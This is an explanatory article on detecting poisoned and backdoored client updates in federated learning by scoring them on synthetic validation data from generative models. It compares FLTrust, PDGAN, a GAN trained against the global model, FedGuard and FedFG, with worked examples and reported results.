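# Synthetic validation data from generative models for detecting poisoned updates in federated learning

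## Why would a server generate its validation data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results without receiving the data. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to Google, which presented it in 2016. Its uses include next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, credit-risk prediction at WeBank and drug discovery by more than ten pharmaceutical companies, according to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020).

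The server cannot inspect clients' data, so it cannot check how a client computed its update, and a malicious client can send a harmful one. One defense scores every update on a validation set, a small collection of labeled examples that the server holds and trusts. Many servers have no such collection, so several research groups have proposed creating a synthetic validation set with a generative model. Whether generated examples can replace collected ones is still an open question.

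### One round of training, and how clients poison it

A round begins when the server sends the current global model, with parameters $w$, to all clients or to a sample of them. Client $i$ trains the model further on its own data set $D_i$, arrives at parameters $w_i$, and returns the client update $g_i = w_i - w$. (Some systems return $w_i$ itself, which carries the same information.) The server then averages the updates. The standard rule, FedAvg, weights each client by its number of training examples:

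$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i|}{N}\,g_i,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta\,g$$

Here $N$ is the total number of examples across the $n$ clients and $\eta$ is a step size. The server sends the new global model to the clients, and the next round starts. Cao and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 2,500 rounds in their experiments.

This average does not limit how much one client can contribute. If 100 clients have equally large data sets, each update has a weight of 1/100, which a client can cancel by multiplying its update by 100. An attacker who controls a single client, either by compromising a genuine device or by registering a fake one, can therefore move the global model wherever they like.

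A poisoned update can come from corrupted training data. In a label-flipping attack on handwritten digits, for example, a malicious client relabels every digit $l$ as $9-l$ without changing the images, then trains as usual. The attacker can also skip training and compute the update directly, which gives finer control over the damage.

An untargeted attack aims to make the global model wrong as often as possible, while a backdoor attack plants hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. To plant a backdoor, a malicious client copies some of its images, stamps the trigger on the copies, changes their labels to the class it wants, trains on the mixture and scales up the resulting update. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. When Cao and colleagues had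 20 of 100 clients attack a handwritten-digit model this way, with the server using plain averaging, the attack success rate reached 1.00. The error on clean digits was 0.02, lower than the 0.04 without an attack, so validation on clean digits would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Honest clients also disagree

The older defenses need no validation data because they compare the clients' updates with one another. The server can take the median of each parameter across clients, discard the largest and smallest values before averaging (the trimmed mean), or keep only the update closest to its neighbors (Krum). All three methods assume that honest updates resemble each other and poisoned ones stand out.

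Real client data weaken that assumption. One phone owner photographs birds and another photographs trucks, so their models move in different directions although both are honest. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). To imitate it, they usually divide an ordinary benchmark among the clients, drawing their shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that add up to one. A large value of the distribution's parameter, alpha, gives every client a similar share of each class, while a small value gives most of a class to a few clients. In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026) call an alpha of 0.9 moderately skewed and 0.5 highly skewed. Cao and colleagues used their own parameter, $q$, for which higher values mean more skew. With ten classes, $q=0.1$ means no skew, and $q=0.5$ sends half of each digit's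 images to one tenth of the clients.

In their experiments, the median rule had an error of 0.06 on digits without an attack, whether or not the data were skewed. Under the Trim attack, which an earlier group designed against the median and the trimmed mean, the error rose to 0.13 with evenly spread data and to 0.43 with skewed data ($q=0.5$). Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) add in *FLShield* that under non-IID data honest updates can look more divergent than malicious ones, in which case an outlier filter removes the wrong clients.

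The same problem appears in theory. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025) cites a lower bound for aggregation rules that treat clients interchangeably: if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of clients is malicious, the aggregate's expected squared error is at least $\varepsilon\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ bounds the squared distances between honest updates. The unavoidable error therefore grows as honest clients disagree more. The natural way around this limit is to use information from outside the current round's updates, such as a validation set.

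### Two ways to use a validation set

The more direct use is to run each client's model on the validation examples and record its accuracy or its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The server then accepts the models whose scores pass a threshold. A fixed threshold is a constant chosen in advance, while a relative threshold depends on the other scores in the round. For example, Zafar and colleagues' method can set the threshold at the mean, or split the scores into two clusters and keep the cluster that contains the best client. Two measures of how well such a filter works are the detection rate (the share of malicious updates it rejects) and the honest-client rejection rate.

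Researchers disagree about how well scoring clients by loss works. An early form, Loss Function-based Rejection, drops the clients with the highest loss, but the server must know beforehand how many to drop. Cao and colleagues write that it fails in many cases. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) count it among the stronger defenses in *FedVal*, and object mainly that the server must know the number of attackers. Their own method avoids this requirement by weighting clients in the average according to validation performance, so that a poor score reduces a client's influence.

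FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, compares updates instead of testing models. In each round the server trains the global model on its own trusted examples (a "root data set" in their vocabulary) and obtains a reference update $g_0$. It then measures the angle between each client update and the reference:

$$c_i=\frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|},\qquad TS_i=\max(0,c_i)$$

The cosine $c_i$ is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle and negative beyond that. Clipping at zero turns it into the trust score $TS_i$, so an update that points against the reference gets no weight at all. The server also rescales every update to the length of the reference and takes the weighted average:

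$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

A toy model with two parameters makes the rule concrete. Let the reference be $g_0=(1,0)$. Two honest clients send $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(1.2,\,-1.6)$, and a malicious client sends $(-8,\,6)$. With equal weights, plain averaging gives $(-2,\,1.67)$, which moves the first parameter backwards. Under FLTrust the trust scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, since the malicious cosine of $-0.8$ clips to zero. The second honest update has length 2 and shrinks to $(0.6,\,-0.8)$. The result is

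$$\frac{0.8\,(0.8,\,0.6)+0.6\,(0.6,\,-0.8)}{1.4}\approx(0.71,\,0)$$

Suppose the attacker is more careful and sends $(6,\,8)$, which leans towards the reference and earns a trust score of 0.6. Without rescaling, this update's length of 10 would dominate the average, which would come to $(2.48,\,2.16)$. With rescaling, the average is $(0.68,\,0.24)$. The attacker still shifts the average, but only as far as one ordinary client could. An honest client also gets a weight of zero if its data produce an update more than 90 degrees away from the one produced by the server's examples.

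Clipping and rescaling both matter. On skewed digit data, the full method kept the error at 0.05 or 0.06 under every attack Cao and colleagues tried. Without clipping, the error was 0.28 with no attack and 0.90 or more under attack. Without rescaling, a scaled-up backdoor update raised the error to 0.94.

The two uses of a validation set require different kinds of examples. FLTrust trains on them, so they must have roughly the same effect on the model as the clients' data. A loss or accuracy score only needs examples on which a damaged model does visibly worse than a sound one, but it misses any change that doesn't affect the predictions on those examples. Valadi and colleagues also warn that attacks that alter a few key weights have evaded checks that compare update directions.

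### The examples a server needs and cannot collect

The number of examples needed is rarely the obstacle to using real validation data. Cao and colleagues used 100, and Valadi and colleagues report substantial robustness with ten per class. Collecting that many can be easy. Google has its employees type on Gboard to create trusted text, and a company that needs labeled digits can hire people to label them. When labeling is cheap and the client population is familiar, a generator seems an unnecessary complication.

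The harder requirements are that the examples be clean, correctly labeled and representative of the clients' data. Cao and colleagues accept that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the trusted set, and its protection also weakens as the set leans towards one class. Their proof that training converges assumes that the server's examples and every client's data come from the same distribution. In their main experiments, the clients' data mostly differ from one another, but the trusted set matches the overall mix because they drew it uniformly from all the clients' pooled clean data. A real server could not do that, because federated learning is meant to avoid pooling client data.

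Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues argue in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that a server can hardly know the distribution of its clients' data, and that holding validation data may itself breach the privacy that the system promises. *GuardFed* (2025) says that it is often infeasible for one server to collect a large enough set. Validation data is hardest to collect where federated learning is most attractive, as in medicine. One benchmark in the FLTrust experiments consists of tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, and for such a task the server would need the patients' consent and a pathologist's time.

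The server could instead ask clients to validate updates, since they have the right data. Kabir and colleagues built FLShield on this idea. Malicious validators can report false scores, so FLShield filters the reports. A validator may also try to reconstruct another client's training data from that client's model, so FLShield sends out blends of several clients' models. These safeguards make the system considerably more complex.

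A server can use a generative model to get a balanced set of validation images without labeling them by hand. For example, it can request twenty images of each class and use the requested class as the label. However, the generated images may not match their labels.

### Kinds of generator

Four families of generative model recur in this literature.

A conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) uses a form in which the generator produces an image from random noise and a class label, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed.

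A variational autoencoder also has two parts, but they are trained toward the same goal. An encoder compresses each example into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the example from the code. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution, so the decoder can later generate new examples from randomly drawn codes without the encoder. In the conditional version, the decoder also takes a class label.

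Flow matching treats generation as movement. A network learns a velocity $v_\theta(x,t)$ for every point $x$ and time $t$, and a sample travels from noise at time 0 to realistic data at time 1 by following

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

as *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) sets out. Training is ordinary regression: the network fits the velocities that would carry noise samples to real examples. There is no opponent to balance, and *FedFG* (2026) gives stable generation under non-IID data as a reason for choosing the technique.

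A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise that has been added to real images in varying amounts. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion guide each step with a written prompt, so a class label can be given as a phrase.

Simpler models can generate tables of numbers and categories. *GuardFed* uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that describes each column separately and then the dependence between columns.

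Unlike these methods, which all generate data, Fang and colleagues' defense FoundationFL generates synthetic updates. It adds copies of one selected client's update before taking a median or trimmed mean, and uses no validation set.

### What the generator learns from

A generator can learn from four sources. The source matters more to the server than the choice of network because it determines what the server must already have and who could corrupt the generated examples.

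The server can train the generator on data it holds. Zafar and colleagues describe an earlier GAN-based defense by Zhao and colleagues as working this way, and *FedFG* notes that server-side generators may depend on clean auxiliary data. Such a generator can produce more samples from a small dataset, but it cannot learn classes or styles that the dataset lacks, so the original problem remains in a milder form.

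A server can use the global model to generate validation data. Zafar and colleagues put the current global model in the discriminator's place and train the generator until that model assigns each image the requested label. This uses no real images, and the generated ones may be unrecognizable to a person. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the sequence of global models from the early rounds to construct examples intended to train a network about as well as the clients' real data would. Neither method needs outside data, but both derive their trusted examples from models that the clients, including any malicious ones, helped to train.

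A generator can learn from client data if the clients train it. In *FedGuard*, each client fits a conditional variational autoencoder to its own data and sends the decoder to the server along with its update. In *FedFG*, clients train flow-matching generators. Of the four sources, this one is closest to the clients' own data, but it also gives an attacker a second thing to poison.

Finally, the server can use a generator that someone else has trained on images from the web. Alharbi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2, with prompts refined through ChatGPT-3.5, to generate 14,523 images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and 20,475 for a benchmark of 525 bird species. The federation's clients do not influence such a generator, but it was not trained on their data either, so the distribution gap, the difference between the generated examples and the clients' data,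 may be wide. The server must also trust the web data used to train the generator.

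## How can the server train its own generator?

The server can train its own generator using examples collected outside the federation, the models that clients helped to train, or both.

### PDGAN and its outside data

*PDGAN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2019), short for poisoning defense generative adversarial network, uses a GAN on the server to reconstruct training data from the model updates during federated training. The server then audits each client's model by measuring its accuracy on the generated examples. If the accuracy is below a preset threshold, the server treats the client as an attacker and leaves its parameters out of that round. Zhao and colleagues report that the method defends against poisoning on two benchmarks of small grayscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The journal version, *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated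 learning using generative adversarial networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), keeps the audit and the two benchmarks.

It is odd for a federated server to reconstruct training data that clients meant to keep private. Abad and colleagues list the same technique as an attack on federated learning, because an adversary with a good generator can recover that data. Audit images that resemble the clients' images more closely are better for validation, but they also disclose more.

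Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, raise a different objection, that Zhao and colleagues' GAN needs centralized data for training. This is compatible with reconstruction from updates if the updates guide the generator and the discriminator learns what real data look like from outside images. Zafar and colleagues don't say how much outside data the method needs, but whether it is worth using depends on the amount. FLTrust works with 100 trusted examples, so a server that already holds 100 clean, labeled and representative images could score updates on those and skip the GAN. A generator trained on outside data helps only if there are fewer than 100 outside images or they are unlabeled.

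To audit updates by accuracy, the server also needs the correct class label for every generated image. An ordinary GAN doesn't provide these labels because it learns only to imitate images.

### Training a generator against the global model

Zafar and colleagues designed a generator that needs no outside images or separate labels. They use the current global model in place of the discriminator, keep its parameters fixed, and train only the generator, which starts from random weights. They later revised their paper and retitled it *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*.

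In each training step the server draws random noise $z$ and a class label $y$. The generator $G_\theta$ turns the pair into an image, and the global model, with parameters $w$, assigns a probability to every class. The loss is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the requested label:

$$L_G(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\left[-\log p_w\big(y\mid G_\theta(z,y)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the server requests a 7 and the global model gives the generated image a probability of 0.05 of being a 7. The loss is then $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. The server calculates how changing each pixel would raise that probability, then traces this back through the generator to adjust its weights. When later images requested as 7s reach a probability of 0.90, the loss has fallen to about 0.1. Training stops early once the generator meets the stopping criterion.

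Unlike an ordinary discriminator, the global model stays fixed while the generator trains, so the generator only has to find inputs that the model assigns to the requested class. Because the loss does not reward images for looking like digits, they may be unrecognizable.

After training the generator, the server uses it to produce $q$ images of each of the $C$ classes, which form a synthetic validation set of $K=qC$ images (for example, 200 images with twenty per digit). It runs every client's model on this set, filters the clients by accuracy or loss, and passes the accepted models to an aggregation rule such as FedAvg.

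The server trains the generator on the global model it has just sent out, and can do so while the clients are still training. This order gives some protection because the current round's updates cannot influence the images used to check them. An attacker can corrupt the images only by having changed the global model in an earlier round.

### Three rules for the cut-off

Zafar and colleagues compare a fixed threshold like PDGAN's with two relative ones. The first is the round's mean score. The second uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the scores into two groups, and the server keeps the group with the best score.

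In a round with ten clients, seven honest models might have accuracies of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90 on the synthetic images, and three malicious ones 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10. Using a fixed threshold of 0.80, using the mean accuracy of 0.69 as a threshold, and clustering the accuracies would all correctly separate the honest models from the malicious ones.

On a harder task, the honest models might score between 0.40 and 0.47 while the malicious models' scores stay the same. Both relative rules would still separate the two groups, but the fixed threshold would reject every client. However, the relative rules reject someone in almost every round, even when there is no attack. If all ten clients are honest, some still score below the mean unless every score is identical, and K-means still splits them into two groups.

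### Results when clients have similar data

The experiments used 100 clients and ran for 200 rounds. In each round, the server selected ten clients at random, and each trained for ten passes over its own data. The classifier was LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, for the two grayscale benchmarks and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Zafar and colleagues made 10, 20 or 30 percent of the clients malicious and had them attack every time the server selected them.

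They used four attacks, all of them conspicuous:

- Random noise: the attackers add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to their updates, and all submit the same result.
- Label flipping: the attackers shift every label by one class (0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and so on), train, and multiply the update by four.
- Sign flipping: the attackers reverse their update and multiply it by five.
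- Inner product manipulation: the attackers estimate the average honest update and send a negative multiple of it, after searching for the multiple that does the most harm.

Sign flipping is a strong attack even when few clients use it. If nine honest clients send roughly the same update $g$ and one attacker sends $-5g$, the plain average is about $0.4g$, so learning slows down. With two attackers among the ten clients, the average is about $-0.2g$, and the model moves backwards.

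When the clients' data were nearly IID (alpha of 100), all three filters had a detection rate of 1.00 on every benchmark, under every attack and at every proportion of malicious clients. The mean and cluster filters also kept the accuracy of the global model within about 0.01 of its level without attackers: 0.99 on MNIST, 0.88 or 0.89 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.87 or 0.88 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent malicious clients shows the contrast with other rules:

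| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Inner product manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Geometric median | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| MultiKrum | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Generated images, fixed threshold | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Generated images, mean | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
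| Generated images, clusters | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The geometric median and MultiKrum both combine updates without using validation data. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. MultiKrum discards a set number of updates that lie far from the rest and averages the others.

The fixed threshold failed on CIFAR-10 even without an attack, rejecting about 97 percent of the honest updates. Its perfect detection rate there means very little, because rejecting every update would also catch all the poisoned ones. The same rule worked well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Zhao and colleagues tested PDGAN, which also uses a threshold chosen in advance, on those two benchmarks, so they could easily have missed this weakness.

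With few attackers, the generator adds almost nothing. At 10 percent malicious clients, the geometric median kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 0.87 or 0.88 under all four attacks, as good as any filter with generated images. It probably collapsed at 30 percent because attackers sometimes outnumbered honest clients in a round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, this happens in about eight of 200 rounds, and a rule that follows the majority then follows the attackers. At 20 percent, the expected number of such rounds is slightly less than one per run, which may be why the coordinate-wise median finished at 0.99 on MNIST under sign flipping and at 0.10 under inner product manipulation with the same number of attackers. The most convincing advantage of generated images in these results is that a score based on them does not depend on which side has the majority.

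The comparison of detection rates with MultiKrum is less informative than it looks because MultiKrum removes a fixed number of updates per round. At 10 percent malicious clients, it discards exactly one of the ten updates. The ten randomly drawn clients include no attacker in about a third of rounds and two or more in some others, so MultiKrum could catch only about 67 percent of attackers even if it removed one whenever one was present. With nearly IID data and 10 percent malicious clients, its reported rate is 0.67 or 0.68 in nine of the twelve combinations of benchmark and attack, and 0.60, 0.57 and 0.54 in the other three. Most of MultiKrum's misses in these runs therefore come from its limit of one removal per round.

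Zafar and colleagues also overstate the gap in their text. They put MultiKrum's detection rate on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent malicious clients below 0.20, but their tables give values between 0.70 and 0.76 at every level of skew. Their appendix lists backdoors among the four attacks but then describes inner product manipulation instead, and they confirm in their limitations that they tested no backdoors.

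### The cost of retraining

Abad and colleagues point out in their survey that the data distribution drifts over the rounds, so a GAN used for defense needs continuous training. Zafar and colleagues train the generator against each new global model and measure how much training it needs by counting iterations before early stopping. The count is highest in the first rounds and drops sharply as the global model stabilizes. With skewed client data, the generator needs more iterations on average, and the count falls more slowly.

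The server trains the generator when it would otherwise be waiting for the clients. Scoring takes little computation by comparison, since testing ten models on 200 images requires 2,000 predictions. A low iteration count shows only that the generator quickly found images that the global model classifies as requested, which is not evidence that the images have become better validation data.

### What the score measures

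Each image in this synthetic validation set has the label the server requested, and the generator has learned to produce images that the global model classifies under the requested label. A client's accuracy on the set is therefore very nearly the share of images on which its model agrees with the previous global model.

The relation can be made exact. Let $\delta$ be the share of synthetic images on which the global model itself misses the requested label. On all the other images, a client's model gives the requested label exactly when it agrees with the global model. The two measures can differ only on the share $\delta$, so for client $i$

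$$\left|\text{accuracy}_i-\text{agreement}_i\right|\le\delta$$

If the generator has trained well and $\delta$ is 0.02, a client with an accuracy of 0.90 agrees with the previous global model on 88 to 92 percent of the images. The calculation does not use the true class of any real image.

A client can therefore get a nearly perfect score by returning the global model unchanged, which gives an accuracy of $1-\delta$. Under the cluster rule, this client may well have the best score in the round and so determine which group the server keeps.

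Zafar and colleagues argue that the images are useful because they populate the decision boundaries, where a small change in the model changes the predicted class. But the loss does not obviously produce such images, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the global model becomes more confident, which pushes the images away from the boundaries. Early stopping might leave some of them nearby, but only as a side effect.

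Agreement with the previous model is still worth measuring. If that model is sound, an update that disagrees with it on most images is probably damaging, and all four attacks in the experiments cause this kind of damage. This leaves open what happens when the previous model is a poor reference.

### The first rounds

Training starts from a global model with random weights. Its classes are arbitrary regions of the space of possible images, and a generator trained against it learns to produce images in those regions. An honest client trains for ten passes on real digits, which gives its model no incentive to preserve the regions. Its score may therefore be close to chance, like an attacker's, and the mean rule would then accept and reject clients more or less at random. A high fixed threshold could reject every client, and a server that then keeps its old model would start the next round with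 the same random weights.

The near-IID results suggest that this blind period was short. With 10 percent malicious clients, about 200 malicious updates reach the server over 200 rounds, so a detection rate that rounds to 1.00 means that at most about one was missed. The attacks may have been easier to detect because they were crude. A network that gives every image the same class scores 0.10 on a balanced ten-class set, and an honest network has to score only slightly higher to be distinguishable. A subtler attacker could find the first rounds easier to exploit, and skewed data might prolong the blind period. *FedGuard*, whose generators come from the clients, claims to provide protection from the first round. A server could also start from a pretrained global model if it has one it trusts.

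### A global model that is already poisoned

Suppose an attack has succeeded and the global model now classifies real 4s as 9s and real 9s as 4s. If the server requests a 4 and the generator produces a recognizable digit, the image that the global model classifies as a 4 will look like a 9. The server then stores that image with the label 4.

An honest client that has corrected the mistake is now marked wrong on both classes and scores 0.80, while a malicious client that preserves it scores 1.00. With seven honest clients and three malicious ones, the mean is 0.86, so the mean rule accepts all three attackers and rejects all seven honest clients. The cluster rule gives the same result. A fixed threshold of 0.75 would accept all ten clients, which at least lets the honest majority begin to repair the model.

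Unrecognizable images make the outcome harder to predict, because a client can correct its treatment of real 4s and 9s without changing its response to the generated images. Similarly, if a backdoor trigger reliably makes the global model predict one class, the generator can easily lower its loss for that class by drawing something like the trigger. Honest clients whose updates weaken the backdoor would then receive lower scores. Zafar and colleagues started from random weights and did not examine recovery from an already poisoned model.

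An attacker can also poison the model gradually, because the reference changes with the model. If each round changes the predictions on 1 percent of inputs, each updated model agrees with the previous one on the other 99 percent. After 50 rounds, the model could differ from the original on up to half of all inputs, though no single step looked suspicious. FLTrust's trusted examples stay the same across rounds, so they do not drift.

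Because the attacker receives the same global model as every other client, it can train a generator by the same procedure, produce similar images and check its poisoned model against them before submitting it. Its generator won't match the server's exactly, since the noise and starting weights will differ, but the attacker needs only a good estimate of its poisoned model's score. Zafar and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the defense for future work.

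### An honest client that has learned something new

A useful update changes some of the global model's predictions. If those changes affect the synthetic images, learning lowers the client's score.

Suppose nine clients have familiar data and score 0.95 each, while a tenth has many good photographs of trucks, a class that the global model has barely learned. The generator's "trucks" are whatever patterns the global model happens to put in that class. After training on real trucks, the tenth client's model classifies many of these patterns differently and scores 0.80. The mean is 0.935, so the server accepts the nine updates that add little and rejects the one that contains the missing information about trucks. K-means puts the tenth update in a group by itself, so it is rejected under that method too.

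With nearly IID data, this problem mostly disappears. Honest clients learn similar things in a round, so their scores fall together and a relative threshold falls with them. Wrongly rejecting a few does little harm, since the accepted clients hold similar data. But the filter then relies on honest clients resembling one another. The median and Krum rely on the same assumption, and validation data was supposed to remove the need for it. On heavily skewed data, the mean filter's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 0.10, no better than guessing, even without an attack.

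Real images from outside the federation would weaken the circularity, which makes PDGAN's dependence on centralized data easier to defend. Zafar and colleagues regard that dependence as a violation of federated learning's privacy principle, but public images, or images that the server's own staff collect, disclose nothing about the clients. The server could check the reference with even a few dozen of them. If the global model misclassifies most of the trusted 4s, the server should not rely on the 4s generated from it. This check would catch the swapped digits, though clean images would still not reveal a backdoor.

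## What happens when clients supply the generator?

Clients can train a generator on their own images, without outside data or guidance from the global model. FedGuard collects a separate image generator from every client. FedFG merges the clients' generators into one that produces a network's internal features instead of images.

### A decoder from every client

Chelli, Prigent and colleagues presented *FedGuard* at the IEEE Cluster conference in 2023. (Jiang, Shen and colleagues used the same name for an unrelated defense in 2025.) *FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024) describes a round of the 2023 method as follows. The server sends out the global model and a conditional variational autoencoder. Each client trains both on its own data, then returns the updated model and the decoder but keeps the encoder. The server generates labeled images with the decoders and tests every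 client's model on them. It excludes the models that perform poorly and averages the rest.

The decoder learns from real images, so its output does not depend on the state of the global model. It can produce recognizable digits in round one if the client trains it for long enough. *FedGuard* would then avoid the first rounds in which Zafar and colleagues' method cannot detect poisoned updates.

Chelli and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients and four attacks: label flipping, sign flipping, additive noise and the same-value attack, in which a client submits one constant for all its parameters. They report that it succeeded with up to 50 percent malicious clients, where other strategies failed. The last three attacks can damage a model so badly that almost any set of plausible digits would reveal the problem. Label flipping is a harder test because the attacker's model still recognizes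 shapes and only mislabels them.

### The cost of sending decoders

Bellafqira and colleagues object that FedGuard may not scale because it requires a lot of communication and places heavy demands on clients' hardware. Chelli and colleagues describe the overhead as tunable. How much it matters depends on the size of the decoder relative to the classifier. The standard LeNet-5 classifier for grayscale images has 61,706 parameters. A simple digit decoder, with 30 inputs, one layer of 400 units and 784 output pixels, has 326,784. Sending both would make each upload about six times as large as sending the classifier alone. The same decoder would add little to the upload of a classifier with 11 million parameters, but classifiers that large are usually used for harder images, which need a bigger decoder.

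Clients may not need to send a decoder every round. In most experiments a client's images stay the same during training, so a decoder that has learned them once remains usable. *Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings Aided by Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) describes such a schedule to help training on skewed data. Clients upload an encoder and a classifier in each preliminary round, and add the decoder only in the last one. With the same schedule, FedGuard's clients would upload much less data, but a poisoned decoder would stay in use until the server requested a new one.

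Bellafqira and colleagues instead propose that the server keep a secret set of real test images and observe how each client's model processes them internally. This spares the clients the extra work, but the server again needs trusted images.

### Features instead of images

*FedFG*, by Wang, Pan and Yao, splits each client's network into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns the features into class probabilities. In their experiments, the extractor is LeNet-5's two convolutional layers and the classifier is its three remaining layers. The extractor never leaves the client, which instead uploads a generator that imitates the extractor's output.

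*FedCG* (2021) already used this split, with a conditional GAN as the generator. FedFG replaces the GAN with flow matching and adds a check on the clients. In each round a client first trains its extractor and classifier on its images in the ordinary way. It then freezes the extractor and trains the generator. For an image with label $y$ and features $h_1$, the client draws random noise $h_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and forms a point on the way from one to the other:

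$$h_t=t\,h_1+(1-t)\,h_0+\sigma\epsilon$$

The last term is a little extra noise. The generator receives $h_t$, $t$ and $y$, and learns by least squares to predict the velocity, $h_1-h_0$.

Unlike a FedGuard decoder, this generator goes out of date. The extractor changes every round, which changes the features the generator should imitate, so clients have to retrain and resend the generator. Each client also has its own extractor, and these are not averaged across clients, so the same feature could in principle mean different things on different clients. Only the shared classifier, which every client starts from each round, pushes the extractors towards a common representation.

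### Two scores for each client

When the uploads arrive, the server averages all the generators, using weights from the previous round. It uses this provisional generator to produce features for labels drawn uniformly from the $K$ classes, so that a class that few clients hold counts as much as any other. It then runs every client's classifier on the same features.

The accuracy score $s_i$ is the share of generated features to which client $i$'s classifier gives the requested label. The server divides it by the sum over all $N$ clients:

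$$\alpha_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

It rejects the client if $\alpha_i$ is below $1/(2N)$, meaning the client scored less than half the average. If seven honest clients score 0.90 and three malicious ones score 0.10, the average is 0.66 and the cut-off is 0.33.

The outlier score ignores the labels and compares the classifiers with one another. For two clients that assign probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ to the classes, the server computes the Hellinger distance

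$$d_H(p_i,p_j)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left\|\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p_j}\right\|_2$$

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no class in common. With two classes, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.63 apart. A client's outlier score $o_i$ is its average distance to all the other clients. The server sets the limit with the Hampel rule:

$$\tau=m+3\times1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}$$

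Here $m$ is the median of the outlier scores, and MAD is the median distance of the scores from $m$. Suppose seven honest clients have scores from 0.37 to 0.43 in steps of 0.01, and three malicious clients have scores of 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64. The median is 0.415, the MAD is 0.03 and the limit is 0.55, so the server rejects exactly the three malicious clients. If all ten clients are honest and score between 0.37 and 0.46, the limit is 0.53 and the server rejects none. This rule improves on Zafar and colleagues' mean and cluster rules, which exclude at least one client in almost every round.

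The server accepts only clients that pass both tests. It averages their classifiers and generators, weighted in proportion to their accuracy scores, and sends out the result.

### What FedFG achieved

Wang and colleagues used ten clients and 100 rounds, with one, two or three malicious clients that usually began attacking in round 20. They tested sign flipping, inner product manipulation and MPAF, in which fake clients pull the global model towards a bad model the attacker has chosen and scale up their updates.

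With evenly spread data, FedFG had the best accuracy in every setting: about 0.95 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST, and between 0.52 and 0.56 on CIFAR-10, where LeNet-5 is a weak classifier to begin with. The lead on CIFAR-10, which *FedFG* describes as substantial, varies a lot. With three attackers, it was 0.06 over the next best method under inner product manipulation but only 0.01 under sign flipping.

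Skewed data give a more interesting picture. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

| Method | Sign flipping, 2 attackers | Inner product, 2 | MPAF, 2 | Sign flipping, 3 attackers | Inner product, 3 | MPAF, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
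| DPR-PPFL | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GAN-Filter | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| FedFG | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

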